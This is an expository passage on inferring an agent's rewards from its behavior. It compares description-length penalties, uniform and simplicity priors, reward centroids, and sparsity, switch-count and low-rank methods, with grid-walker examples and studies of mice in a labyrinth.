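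Hirotugu Akaike had earlier proposed deducting a fixed 1 per parameter, or 1.44 bits, from the natural logarithm of the likelihood. Schwarz's penalty is stricter from eight observations on. Grünwald and Roos explain that each criterion has an advantage. If the true model is on a finite list, BIC eventually selects the smallest model that contains it, while Akaike's criterion always has some chance of selecting a larger one. Akaike's criterion tends to predict slightly better, and no method can fully combine the two advantages. An observer who wants to know the walker's reward, and not just the next move, has more reason to care about BIC's advantage.

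BIC holds only for sufficiently regular models, in which the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters. Softmax agents usually meet this condition, as does the slip rate on the grid, but reward weights under the walker's noise model don't. A small change in the weight for mud usually leaves every best move, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged. Alice needs only enough digits in the weights to show which moves are best, and the number of digits need not grow with the record.

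### Listing every slip

A single one-time clause doesn't shorten the total description if ε is 0.1. The observer could instead list all 15 slips at once and assume that the walker otherwise never errs. Quinlan and Rivest provide an efficient code for such a list, and Grünwald and Roos use the same code to specify which variables belong in a model. Alice first sends the number of exceptions, k, which takes log₂(n + 1) bits. She then sends their positions, which takes log₂ C(n, k) bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. On the grid she also has to send the direction of each exceptional move.

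Both hypotheses need 6.64 bits for the goal. The rest is as follows:

| | Noise | Listed exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Slip rate or number of exceptions | 3.82 | 7.65 |
| Which moves are exceptional | 76.86 | 73.63 |
| Directions of the exceptional moves | 23.77 | 23.77 |
| Total | 104.46 | 105.06 |

The two hypotheses' totals differ by 0.6 bits, although one describes a person who heads for the goal and makes mistakes at random, and the other describes a person who makes no mistakes and values 15 detours for their own sake.

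The near-tie arises because listing the exceptions is equivalent to using a noise model that learns its error rate along the way. Quinlan and Rivest, crediting Rissanen, note that Alice gets exactly the same code length as with the list if she sends the moves one at a time, marking each as regular or exceptional. If s of the first t moves were exceptional, she gives the next move a probability of (s + 1)/(t + 2) of being exceptional too, which is Laplace's rule of succession. The remaining 0.6 bits come only from the approximate number of bits assigned to the slip rate.

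Why does one clause lose 3.9 bits when all 15 together nearly break even? There are two reasons:

- **Order:** 15 separate clauses take 138.4 bits, but this pays for the order in which Alice lists them, and the order is irrelevant. The joint code doesn't pay for it. In that code, the first position takes 7.64 bits, but going from 14 positions to 15 adds only 3.63.
- **Noise:** as long as some slips remain unlisted, the noise model has to stay on, and the 185 regular moves take 20.81 bits. Only after listing the last slip can the observer switch it off and save those bits.

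This matters for any method that searches by adding one clause at a time. If the observer keeps ε at 0.1 while listing the slips, the total rises by about 17.6 bits, then falls by 20.8 when the noise is removed. A search that stops as soon as the total rises will never get past the first clause. Stopping early does no harm here, because the full list is no better, but the same search could miss a set of clauses that lowers the total only when all of them are included.

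The next walk can distinguish the two hypotheses if the observer doesn't revise the list. The listed-exceptions hypothesis gives any new slip a probability of zero, so the first one refutes it. If the observer can add each new slip to the list, the hypothesis makes no firmer predictions than the noise model, and the two remain tied. Extending the list takes about 5.24 bits per slip, compared with 5.32 under the noise model.

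The tie breaks if the slips follow a pattern. For example, if all 15 had been northward steps in the bakery's cell, with no eastward steps there, adding one 8.23-bit clause would save 78.1 bits.

### What can a longer record change?

A clause adds a fixed number of bits to a hypothesis, but the number it saves in describing the behavior can grow as more moves are recorded. If one hypothesis is L bits longer than another but fits better by an average of d bits per move, its total description becomes shorter after about L/d moves. For example, if the walker always intends to pass the bakery but sometimes slips, the clause saves an average of 4.69 bits per visit and usually makes up for its length by the second visit.

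Even a very long hypothesis can overtake a shorter one this way. Suppose a person has a habitual move in each of the 100 cells, with no common purpose behind the habits. A 200-bit policy-matching table saves about 1.5 bits per move compared with the zero reward, so it ranks higher after about 134 moves. The penalty per reward weight grows slowly, from 3.82 bits for 200 moves to 7.14 bits for 20,000, so any steady improvement in fit will eventually outweigh it. History-matching gains nothing from a longer record, because each new move adds 2 bits to the reward.

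These calculations agree with the general theory. Grünwald and Roos report that if the true distribution belongs to one of a finite list of models, MDL eventually selects the smallest model that contains it with probability 1, under broad conditions. Similar results hold for infinitely many models, for almost all true distributions.

But "smallest model" refers to probabilities of actions, and two reward hypotheses can give the same probabilities. The goal and the table of best moves toward it both encode the record in 100.64 bits. Their own lengths differ by 193.36 bits, and no further moves on this grid, however many, can change that difference. This is reassuring here, because the goal is much shorter in any ordinary description language. For the person who goes back and forth between home and the café, the log-policy and shaped rewards also predict the same behavior, but neither is obviously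 simpler. The choice of language then decides which ranks first, and more data cannot correct a bad choice.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

So far, we have assumed that one of the hypotheses is true, including its noise model. In practice, they may all be wrong, or misspecified, and the observer may then fail to settle on even the hypothesis closest to the truth. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows that this can happen in a surprisingly simple case.

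In one experiment, a fair coin toss determined each data point. After heads, the horizontal position was random and the height varied randomly around 0. After tails, the point was exactly at the origin. Bayesian inference was then used to choose among polynomials of degree 0 to 50. The flat line at height 0 gives the best predictions and is among the simplest candidates. But all the candidates assumed equal noise everywhere, whereas half the points had no noise. With 100 points, Bayesian inference overfitted badly. In the experiments more generally, the posterior moved to ever more complex models as the data grew, even though the priors gave simple models substantial weight.

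The perfectly placed points caused the problem, which disappeared when Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise equal everywhere. Their explanation is that an average of many wrong hypotheses can assign higher probability to the data than the best single hypothesis does. For example, the predictions from an average of many curves can be less spread out in one region than in another, which is impossible for any single candidate. The no-hypercompression inequality rules out large gains of this kind if the best candidate is true, but not if it is only the closest to the truth.

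Uneven noise also weakens the protection against false clauses on the grid. Suppose the walker never slips in half of the cells and slips 15% of the time in the other half, so that the overall rate is still 7.5%. If the walker visits every cell twice, the chance that at least one false clause saves more bits than it adds rises from 17% to 31%, above the inequality's bound of 22%. More visits would eventually remove these false clauses, because regular moves would outnumber the slips. Grünwald and Roos warn that even with finitely many models, MDL may choose very bad ones at fairly large sample sizes before it eventually selects the best one.

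Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, which is usually below 1. Each bit of fit then counts as only η bits, and the rule for an exception clause becomes

η · n · log₂(q/p) > L

The SafeBayes algorithm chooses η by checking how well the resulting posteriors predict each new data point. In the polynomial experiment it chose about 0.4, and the overfitting largely disappeared. With this value in the grid example, a clause would need four identical detours instead of two. Treating η as another unknown and inferring it by Bayes' rule did not reduce the overfitting nearly enough. Akaike's criterion, BIC and cross-validation, which tests each model on data withheld from fitting, also had serious problems in these experiments.

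It is less clear how often this happens outside constructed examples. Grünwald and van Ommen said in 2014 that the question needed further study, and Grünwald and Roos cite later work by De Heide that found the problem in some real data sets. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews several ways to set the learning rate, some of which aim to make the stated uncertainty match the variation across repeats of the study. Jewson also points out that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but the effect of a wrong model generally doesn't. For the walker's observer, a wrong noise model is therefore a more lasting problem than a poor choice of code lengths, at least among rewards that predict different behavior.

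Systematic mistakes are the hardest case. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inferring a simulated person's reward with the correct model of their irrationality and inferring it by always assuming the softmax rule with a confidence of 10. Using the wrong model did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person who sees only a few steps ahead moves on a grid with a large reward at the top and a smaller one at the bottom, and heads for the bottom. An observer who assumes softmax concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

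Ghosal and colleagues, by contrast, found that the softmax rule, with c estimated from the person's behavior, improved reward inference even when the errors were systematic. The two results are compatible, since a confidence of 10 gives errors little probability, while an estimated value can be low enough to treat many biased choices as noise. But when an error always recurs in the same place, like the forgotten shortcut, adding a clause for it still shortens the total description after two visits, and each further visit saves another 5.21 bits. A lower learning rate would only increase the number of visits needed.

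## What does a uniform prior assume that a simplicity prior does not?

A uniform prior gives the same weight to every reward hypothesis in a bounded set. The term −log₂ P(R) is then the same for all of them, so the most probable reward is the one that fits the behavior best, and exception clauses carry no penalty. If the walker steps north once on a route that leads east, adding a clause for that step improves the fit by 5.21 bits without increasing the prior term.

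A uniform prior puts most of its probability on complicated hypotheses, because most hypotheses in a large set are complicated. There are 4^100 tables that list one best move for each cell of the grid, and only about 100 of them lead to a single goal. An observer who gives every table equal weight is therefore almost certain, before seeing any move, that the walker's habits in different cells are unrelated. A simplicity prior instead assumes that rewards with short descriptions in the chosen language are more probable.

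### One record, two rewards

Suppose the rows are numbered from 1 in the south to 10 in the north, and the observer knows that the goal is in column 9 of row 5. The walker starts in column 4 of that row, goes east twice, and then steps north from column 6.

The observer considers 81 hypotheses. One contains only the goal. Each of the others adds a clause that specifies the same move in every cell of one row or column. There are 20 × 4 = 80 such clauses. We again assume that a clause leaves the best moves in all other cells unchanged.

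The only hypothesis that makes all three recorded moves best is the goal plus the clause "in column 6, step north", and it ranks first under a uniform prior. A clause for row 5 would turn the two steps east into slips. Under a simplicity prior, specifying one of the 80 clauses takes 6.32 bits but saves only 5.21 bits in encoding the moves, so the goal alone ranks first by 1.11 bits and the step north counts as a slip.

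The walker has never visited the cell in column 6 of row 2. From there, the reward chosen under the uniform prior predicts a step north with probability 0.925, while the reward chosen under the simplicity prior predicts a step east with the same probability.

An observer who averages over all 81 hypotheses gets less extreme predictions:

| Prior | East | North |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 0.72 | 0.21 |
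| Uniform | 0.58 | 0.34 |

Even under the uniform prior, the average favors east. The clause for column 6 is 37 times as probable as the goal alone, but 64 of the other clauses don't apply to any recorded move, so each fits as well as the goal alone. Nearly all of these predict east, and together they outweigh the clause for column 6.

If the walker then steps north from the unvisited cell, the clause will have saved 10.42 bits in total and will rank first under both priors.

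### The penalty hidden in an average

Averaging can penalize complexity even when the rewards within a class have equal weight. Suppose the walker visits one cell twice. A rigid class contains one reward, which makes east the best move there. A flexible class contains four rewards, one for each possible best move. The table shows the probability of three possible records.

| Moves | Rigid class | Best reward in the flexible class | Average over the flexible class |
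|---|---|---|---|
| East, east | 0.8556 | 0.8556 | 0.2144 |
| East, north | 0.0231 | 0.0231 | 0.0119 |
| North, north | 0.0006 | 0.8556 | 0.2144 |

The flexible class never does worse than the rigid one when each is judged by its best member. But this comparison lets the observer pick the member after seeing the moves. The best-member probabilities for all 16 possible records add up to 3.70, so they can't all come from a single prediction. Probabilities averaged over a class's members do add up to 1, so the flexible class has to divide its probability among the four records in which the walker repeats a move, and it gives less to each of them.

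If the walker goes east twice, the rigid class is ahead by 2.00 bits, which is what a two-part code would use for an entry in the table of moves. If the walker goes north twice, the flexible class is ahead by 8.42 bits, so the penalty doesn't prevent the observer from recognizing a real habit.

A two-part code needs 200 bits for a full table of moves, however few cells the walker has visited. Averaging over all tables penalizes the flexible class only for the visited cells, so if the walker has visited 12 cells, the penalty is at most about 24 bits.

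The penalty on the larger class applies only if the observer first gives the classes comparable weight. If the class of 100 goals and the class of 4^100 tables each get half the weight, a single goal has about 2^193 times the weight of a single table, which is already a simplicity prior. If every hypothesis has the same weight instead, a goal and the table of best moves toward it always remain equally probable.

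### Why does a uniform prior need limits?

Rewards are usually real numbers, and a flat prior over all real numbers is improper, meaning its total weight is infinite. No constant height above zero makes the total 1, because the real line is infinitely long.

Statisticians sometimes use improper priors because the posterior can still have a finite total once the data are included. But when rewards are inferred from behavior in a task that never ends, the posterior total is infinite too, because adding any constant to every reward leaves the agent's choices unchanged and infinitely many reward functions therefore fit equally well. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggested trying the improper prior when the observer doesn't want to set a maximum reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form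 Reward Centroids*, rule it out because the posterior total is infinite.

The usual substitute, which Ramachandran and Amir also proposed, limits each reward value to a fixed range and treats every value in that range as equally likely. If the range is −1 to 1 and each action in each state has its own value, the possible reward functions fill a cube with one dimension per value, or 400 dimensions on the grid.

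Ramachandran and Amir offered other priors for observers who know more. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior suits problems in which most states have rewards near zero. (*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes sparsity and low rank.) A Beta prior with peaks at both ends of the range suits problems with a few goals. They also proved that Ng and Russell's original algorithm amounts to choosing the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, if the agent's policy is optimal and fully known.

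The experiments in "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" used random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two simulated imperfect agents. One had not quite finished learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Averaging over possible rewards under a uniform prior recovered the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and led to better policies. The uniform prior was useful here even though it was wrong, since the true rewards came from a Gaussian distribution.

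Ramachandran and Amir recommended the average reward over the most probable one because the posterior typically has several peaks. They also proved that an observer acting on the agent's behalf minimizes the expected loss by planning with the average reward. For any fixed policy, the expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state. Its average over many reward functions therefore equals its value under the average reward function.

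### Best-case, worst-case and average-case choices

The feasible set contains all reward functions that are consistent with a given policy under a given planner. Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly still has to decide what to do with this set. Lazzati and Metelli divide existing methods into three groups:

- **Best-case** methods pick one reward from the feasible set and act as if it were true. This works well if the guess is right. They include methods that choose the single most probable reward, so an observer who acts only on the hypothesis with the shortest total description belongs here as well.
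- **Worst-case** methods choose the policy whose largest possible loss, over all feasible rewards, is smallest.
- **Average-case** methods minimize the expected loss under a prior.

Lazzati and Metelli develop the worst-case approach in a separate paper, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025). An observer who uses it also learns how large the loss could be, and can ask for more data if it is too large. If the observer has to report a reward instead of a policy, the safest reward may lie outside the feasible set, just as the center of a ring lies outside the ring. That reward is a compromise and may not explain the behavior at all.

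The worst case also needs limits on the rewards. If an agent is perfectly rational, multiplying a feasible reward by 1,000 leaves it feasible and makes every loss 1,000 times as large, so without limits the worst loss can be infinite for every policy. Lazzati and Metelli note that it isn't clear what bias the choice of limits introduces, and that the worst case is generally hard to calculate. They prefer averages, which require choosing a prior.

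### Equal weight for rewards, unequal weight for policies

A uniform prior over the rewards in the cube doesn't make all policies equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove this using an example with two states and two actions in each. In the first state, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it permanently to the second state, where both actions keep it in place. The agent values future rewards almost as much as present ones, so the reward for the single step between states hardly matters.

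The visitor either stays or leaves, and would choose one of two activities in the second room, so there are four deterministic policies. A neutral prior would give each policy a probability of 1/4. Suppose the activity in the first room has reward x, and those in the second have rewards y and z. Staying in the first room, and choosing the activity worth y if ever in the second, is optimal only if x ≥ y ≥ z. Under a uniform prior over rewards, the six possible orders of x, y and z are equally likely, so this policy has a probability of 1/6. In Lazzati and Metelli's terms, the rewards that make it optimal fill a volume of 8/3 out of the cube's 16, while an equal share would be 4.

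The other policy that stays also has probability 1/6, and the two that leave have probability 1/3 each. Before any observation, the uniform prior therefore gives a 2/3 chance that the visitor prefers the second room, just because that room has more activities and one of them is likely to be good.

If rewards can depend only on the state, the bias can be more extreme. Lazzati and Metelli describe two states between which an agent can move freely. Always switching is optimal only if both states have exactly the same reward, which has probability zero under the uniform prior. The prior therefore rules out seeing a perfectly rational agent switch back and forth forever.

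They find a similar bias for agents that choose at random with fixed probabilities. The bias in the example comes from combining the prior with a particular environment. If the consequences of actions are also drawn uniformly at random, all deterministic policies have the same expected share of the cube.

This may not be a defect, since someone who believes that activities have independent, uniformly distributed rewards should expect the visitor to leave. The proof shows that an observer can't be neutral about both rewards and policies in such an environment, but it doesn't show which kind of neutrality is better.

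### A prior that treats policies equally

Lazzati and Metelli choose to be neutral about policies. Their construction starts from a formula for the rewards that make a deterministic policy optimal. Each such reward combines a shaping term, V(s) − γE[V(s′)], with a penalty for each action the policy doesn't take. V is the value of each state under optimal behavior, and the penalty equals what the agent loses by taking that action once.

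Instead of limiting the rewards directly, Lazzati and Metelli limit the values and the penalties. For any one policy, the permitted combinations form a box, and the formula maps each point in the box to a reward function. The mapping stretches or shrinks the volume by a factor that depends on the policy, so they adjust the size of the box to cancel it. With S states and A actions, the rewards for each deterministic policy then have a volume of

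2^S · C₁^S · C₂^(S(A−1))

where C₁ and C₂ are the chosen limits on values and penalties. Nothing in this expression depends on the policy. If the limits are large enough, the new set contains the whole original cube.

The new prior depends on the environment and on the assumed planner. Building a wall would change this prior over a person's preferences, though presumably not the preferences themselves. Lazzati and Metelli also give an example in which a prior that is neutral in one environment is biased in another. They present the new prior as a mathematical tool for choosing an average rather than a belief about where rewards come from.

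### The average explanation is a degenerate one

The centroid of a set is its average point. Lazzati and Metelli derive exact formulas for the centroid of the feasible set under their priors. After shifting and rescaling, which don't affect the ranking of policies, the centroids are:

| Assumed planner | Reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 1 for the agent's action and 0 for the others in visited states; 1/A for every action in unvisited states |
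| Reward plus entropy bonus | log π(a\|s) |
| Softmax rule without the bonus | log π(a\|s) minus the logarithm of the largest action probability in s |

The last two formulas assume that the agent visits every state. The first centroid is a policy-matching reward and the second is the log-policy reward, so averaging all the explanations gives a degenerate one. Because the limits on V are symmetric around zero, every feasible reward with a given shaping term has a counterpart with the opposite term, and these terms cancel in the average. Any information about which states are worth reaching is in the shaping term, so the average retains only the policy.

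The value is 1/A because the record leaves every action possible in an unvisited state, and the prior gives the same weight to each way of completing the policy. Each action is therefore the best one in 1/A of the completions. If the walker is perfectly rational, an observer with this prior could watch it in 99 of 100 cells and still predict its action in the last cell no better than chance.

The centroid is easy to estimate. If the agent is deterministic, the observer needs to see each state on its usual paths only once. For the other two planners, the observer must also estimate the action probabilities, which takes more data.

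Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations on 10-by-10 grids where an agent could move in four directions or stay put. They assumed that the agent's policy was known exactly wherever the agent went. They then reversed the four directions, so that the action for going left moved the agent right, and sometimes also made certain cells off-limits. The policy planned with the centroid behaved much like one designed to match how often the original agent took each action in each state. Both policies returned to cells the original agent had visited and repeated its actions there. The matching policy favored the cells that the agent had visited most, while the centroid policy treated all visited cells alike and often went to a nearby one.

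The alternatives did worse. Copying the policy directly, with random moves in unfamiliar cells, produced behavior that Lazzati and Metelli call "quite meaningless." A best-case method that picked a feasible reward at random produced behavior that had little relation to the original.

These simulations started from a policy rather than a true reward, so they don't show how much an agent with real goals would lose. Repeating familiar actions makes sense only if they still serve their purpose. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the agent visited every state and was either optimal or followed the softmax rule, the centroid makes the same actions optimal in any new environment without added constraints. If a wall then goes up across the walker's grid, a walker following the centroid will walk into it, just as one following the copied table did. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge earlier findings that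 the log-policy reward can fail in new environments, but they defend it as the choice with the smallest average error when the observer knows nothing else.

### The simplicity prior

A simplicity prior in its most general form gives a reward function R the weight

2^(−K(R))

where K(R), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of its shortest program. If no program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1, for the same reason that codeword shares do. The observer doesn't need to limit the size of the rewards or the number of hypotheses. A uniform prior can't cover an infinite list, because any equal weight above zero would add up to infinity. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) makes this point about environments, as a reason to give simpler ones more weight when measuring an agent's general ability.

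*Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (Sezener, 2015) proposed a general framework for estimating a person's values from behavior, on the grounds that human values are too complex to write down by hand. It cited Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, the origin of simplicity priors. The complexity of human values would also be a difficulty for a simplicity prior, which favors oversimplified values until the record of behavior is long enough for a more detailed hypothesis's better fit to outweigh its longer description.

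(The planner is still fixed here. Applying the same prior to planners and rewards together is a harder problem.)

### Parameterization against language

The two priors depend on different arbitrary choices. A uniform prior depends on which parameters the observer uses to describe the rewards. Suppose the walker's dislike of mud has a weight w between 0 and 1. If w is uniform, the chance that it exceeds 0.5 is 50%. If w² is uniform instead, the chance that w exceeds 0.5 is 75%. The walker's behavior doesn't show whether w or w² should be uniform.

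Other priors over real numbers have the same weakness. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) describes each state by a list of features and puts a standard normal prior on each feature's weight. If one feature is a distance, measuring it in kilometers instead of meters makes the typical reward per kilometer under this prior 1,000 times smaller, unless the observer also rescales the prior.

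A simplicity prior is less sensitive to a change of parameter from w to w², because a short program can convert one into the other, which adds at most a fixed number of bits. But the prior depends on the programming language, and an observer can choose a language that favors a particular reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that mixing any chosen environment into a universal prior, which gives some weight to every environment in a very broad class, produces another universal prior. The same construction works for rewards. An observer could reserve 99% of the weight for one favorite reward and divide the remaining 1% according to 2^(−K(R)). The favorite would then take only 0.01 bits to specify, even if it was a history-matching reward that takes 400 bits to describe in an ordinary language. Every other reward would take 6.64 bits more than before.

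A uniform prior over a finite list prevents this trick, since renaming the hypotheses changes nothing. But the observer still decides what goes on the list. In the example with 81 hypotheses, the average favored east under the uniform prior only because the list included 64 clauses that didn't apply to the record. Without them, the average would have given north a probability of 0.78.

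## How do working methods set the penalty, and does it help?

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so working methods penalize a rough, measurable stand-in for description length. Common choices are the total size of the rewards, how often the reward changes, and the number of goals.

### The sum of absolute rewards

Ng and Russell already used such a penalty in 2000. For each state, their algorithm finds the margin by which the observed action beats the next-best one under a candidate reward. Among the rewards that make the observed policy optimal, it picks the one with the largest value of

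(sum of margins over all states) − λ × (sum of |R(s)| over all states)

where no |R(s)| may exceed a fixed limit. The weight λ sets how much margin each unit of reward has to bring. As λ rises, the chosen reward becomes zero in more and more states, and above some threshold it is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell suggested setting λ just below the threshold, which gives the simplest reward that isn't zero everywhere.

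The threshold exists because doubling a reward doubles both the sum of its margins and its penalty. If a reward's margins add up to more than λ times its size, enlarging it improves the score, up to the limit. If no reward meets that condition, the zero reward is best. The threshold therefore depends on the policy and the environment, but not on how many actions the observer has recorded. In a two-part code, by contrast, a longer record gives fit more influence.

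A more natural penalty would be the number of states with a nonzero reward, but that number is hard to minimize. The sum of absolute values is a common substitute because linear programming can handle it. However, it measures the size of the rewards, not the length of their description. On the walker's grid, a reward of 1 at the goal gets a penalty of 1, while a reward of -1 in each of the other 99 cells gets a penalty of 99, although it makes the same routes optimal and takes about as few words to describe.

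### The fewest switches

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay count changes over time instead, in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent acts for T steps, receives an entropy bonus, and may have a different reward at each step. For example, it may explore at first, then look for water and finally go home. The formula with ν now applies at every step:

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

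Nothing follows the last step, so ν_T is 0. The observer can otherwise choose ν freely for every state and every step, which leaves even more rewards to choose from than when the reward is fixed over time. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay choose a reward that changes between consecutive steps as rarely as possible.

This preference can remove most of the freedom in choosing ν. Suppose two rewards explain the same policy, and neither changes over the last two steps. If their values of ν differ by δ(s) at the last step, the rewards also differ by δ(s) at that step, whatever the action. Since neither reward changes, they must differ by δ(s) one step earlier too, which is possible only if the average δ in the next state doesn't depend on the action. On a grid, different actions lead to different cells, so δ must be the same everywhere. The two rewards therefore differ only by a constant, which doesn't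 affect behavior.

The algorithm works backward from the last step. It finds the longest final stretch that one constant reward can explain, starts a new stretch just before it, and repeats until it reaches the first step. It tests each stretch by solving a system of linear equations. It finds each boundary by binary search, so the number of tests grows only with the number of switches times the logarithm of T.

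A greedy method like this one, which makes each stretch as long as possible without planning ahead, can often miss the best overall solution. Here it is exact, for two reasons:

- A constant reward that explains a stretch also explains any part of it. A rival solution therefore can't start its last stretch earlier than the algorithm does, so it has at least as many steps left to explain. The same argument applies to each earlier stretch, and the rival never gets by with fewer switches.
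- The reward chosen for a later stretch doesn't limit how far back the next one can reach. A different choice changes ν at the boundary, but the observer can absorb that change by adding the same potential shaping to every step of the earlier stretch, which keeps its reward constant. (The paper's proof adjusts only the last step of the stretch, which would itself create a switch. Adjusting every step repairs the argument.)

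### How much data does it take to see a switch?

An observer usually has to estimate the policy from trajectories, and even tiny errors would make the reward appear to change at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay therefore give each log-probability a margin of error, which shrinks as visits increase. They look for the fewest reward switches that these margins allow.

The experiment used a 5-by-5 grid with five actions and 50 steps. It tested ten true rewards, each of which switched five times at random moments. The last column of the table scores how well the inferred stretches match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and random guessing averages 0.

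| Trajectories | Average switches found | Match with true stretches |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The method starts with an overly simple reward and adds switches as the data require them. If the agent visits all 25 cells equally often, the margin on the log-probability of an action with probability 0.2 is about 0.14 with 200,000 trajectories and about 0.02 with 8 million. The smallest switches changed each reward value by at most 0.1, so they could easily be too small to detect with the wider margin. The true reward has only five switches and almost always lies within the margins, so the method should rarely find too many.

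An exception clause also needs enough evidence to be accepted, but in that case the trade-off between length and fit is explicit. This method instead uses a confidence level, which was 99.99%. A higher level would widen the margins and make the method slower to accept a switch.

The number of switches is still a crude measure of length. On this grid a reward function has 125 values, one for each action in each cell. Changing one value counts as one switch, and so does changing all 125 at once, although the second change takes far more bits to describe. The method also needs a lot of data. Eight million trajectories contain 400 million moves, more than most observers could record.

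### Few features, and a test in new grids

A reward can also be simple because it always combines the same few patterns. Suppose an observer lists the reward in a table with 125 rows, one for each action in each cell, and 50 columns, one for each step. If every column is a weighted mixture of two patterns, such as liking home and liking water, then 2 × (125 + 50) = 350 numbers are enough to reproduce all 6,250 entries. The table's rank is the smallest number of patterns that can reproduce it this way.

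Minimizing rank directly is hard, so Shehab, Tercan and Ozay minimize the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly one independent pattern contributes to the table. The sum of these values replaces the rank much as a sum of absolute values replaces a count of nonzero entries. A low rank doesn't determine the patterns, because different pairs of patterns can produce the same table.

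They tested whether the low-rank reward would still work after the environment changed. The true reward depended on a home cell and a water cell, with weights that drifted at random. Each method inferred a reward from the agent's exact policy in an open grid. They then computed the best policy for that reward in two new grids, one with barriers and one with "sticky" cells, where every action had an 80% chance of leaving the agent in place. The table shows the log-likelihood each policy gave to the behavior of an agent with the true reward. The values appear to be averages per action, since choosing among five actions at random would score −1.61.

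| Policy | Blocked grid | Sticky grid |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Best for the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Copied from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Best for a reward from dynamic IRL | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Best for a single constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

In the blocked grid, the low-rank reward closed 94% of the gap between copying the old policy and knowing the true reward; in the sticky grid, it closed 73%. The other two inferred rewards did worse than copying in the blocked grid, even though dynamic IRL correctly assumed that the weights drift at random and the constant-reward method received the true features.

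The results support the view that the right kind of simplicity helps a reward transfer, but they cover only two new grids and test the low-rank method, not the one that minimizes switches.

### Reward machines and programs

In some tasks, the reward depends on what has already happened. For instance, an agent that patrols four rooms in order should be rewarded for entering a different room at each stage. A reward machine describes such a task with a few internal states, called nodes, and arrows between them. Each time the agent moves, the machine follows the arrow labeled with the agent's current room, and the reward depends on the node and the label. The patrol task needs four nodes, one for each room that could come next.

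Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, measure a machine's size by its number of nodes. The observer can't see the current node but can compare what the agent does in the same cell after different histories. If the action probabilities differ, the two histories must have led to different nodes. A solver for logical constraints then looks for the smallest machine in which every such pair of histories leads to different nodes. Shehab and colleagues prove that if the observer knows the agent's policy for long enough histories, the resulting machine implies the same behavior as the true one. The required length depends on the number of cells and on an upper limit on the number of nodes, which the observer must supply.

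The number of nodes is closely related to description length. A machine with four nodes and four labels has 16 arrows, and naming each arrow's destination takes 2 bits, or 32 bits in total. A machine that rewarded only an exact recorded history would need about one node per step, so a preference for few nodes penalizes it heavily.

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) rank reward machines by posterior probability in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*. They search for the most probable one with a version of simulated annealing, a random search that accepts worse candidates less often as it proceeds.

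*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) represents rewards as computer programs. A language model proposes reward code as part of an evolutionary search, which produces a program that people can read and check. The inferred rewards led to strong policies in tests that included simulated physical control and Android tasks. The length of each program is an upper bound on the reward's Kolmogorov complexity in that programming language.

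### How many goals does a mouse have?

Two studies with overlapping authors tried to count the goals of the same ten thirsty mice. The mice had spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations, one of which had water.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assumed that a mouse switches among several goals, each with its own reward function, and that the chance of switching depends only on the current goal. They divided the data into 200 trajectories, held out 20% for testing and tried one to four goals. More goals improved the predictions, but BIC, which penalizes each parameter, favored two. The researchers called these goals "thirsty" and "tired". BIC also favored two goals for another group of ten mice that weren't short of water, although these mice seemed to be exploring rather than looking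 for water.

In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) used a small neural network to let switches depend on everything the mouse had done so far. They divided the thirsty mice's data into 238 trajectories of 500 moves, then repeatedly trained on four fifths of them and tested on the rest.

| Number of goals | Log-likelihood on held-out data |
|---|---|
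| 1 | −0.871 |
| 2 | −0.760 |
| 3 | −0.646 |
| 4 | −0.587 |
| 5 | −0.546 |
| 6 | −0.521 |

Sheng and colleagues chose three goals (finding water, returning home and exploring). They argue that the improvement in likelihood levels off from four goals on, and that using three allows a direct comparison with earlier work. But adding the fourth goal improves the likelihood about half as much as adding the third, and the likelihood is still rising at six goals.

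BIC would probably not have selected three goals either. Each extra goal adds a reward function with 508 values and 129 network weights. With 95,200 training moves, BIC's penalty for each extra goal would be about 5,300 bits. If the published training likelihoods are averages per move, a fourth goal improves the fit by about 7,700 bits, a fifth by 6,100 and a sixth by 3,400, so BIC would select five. The calculation is rough, partly because some reward values have no effect on behavior, but leaving those out doesn't change the answer.

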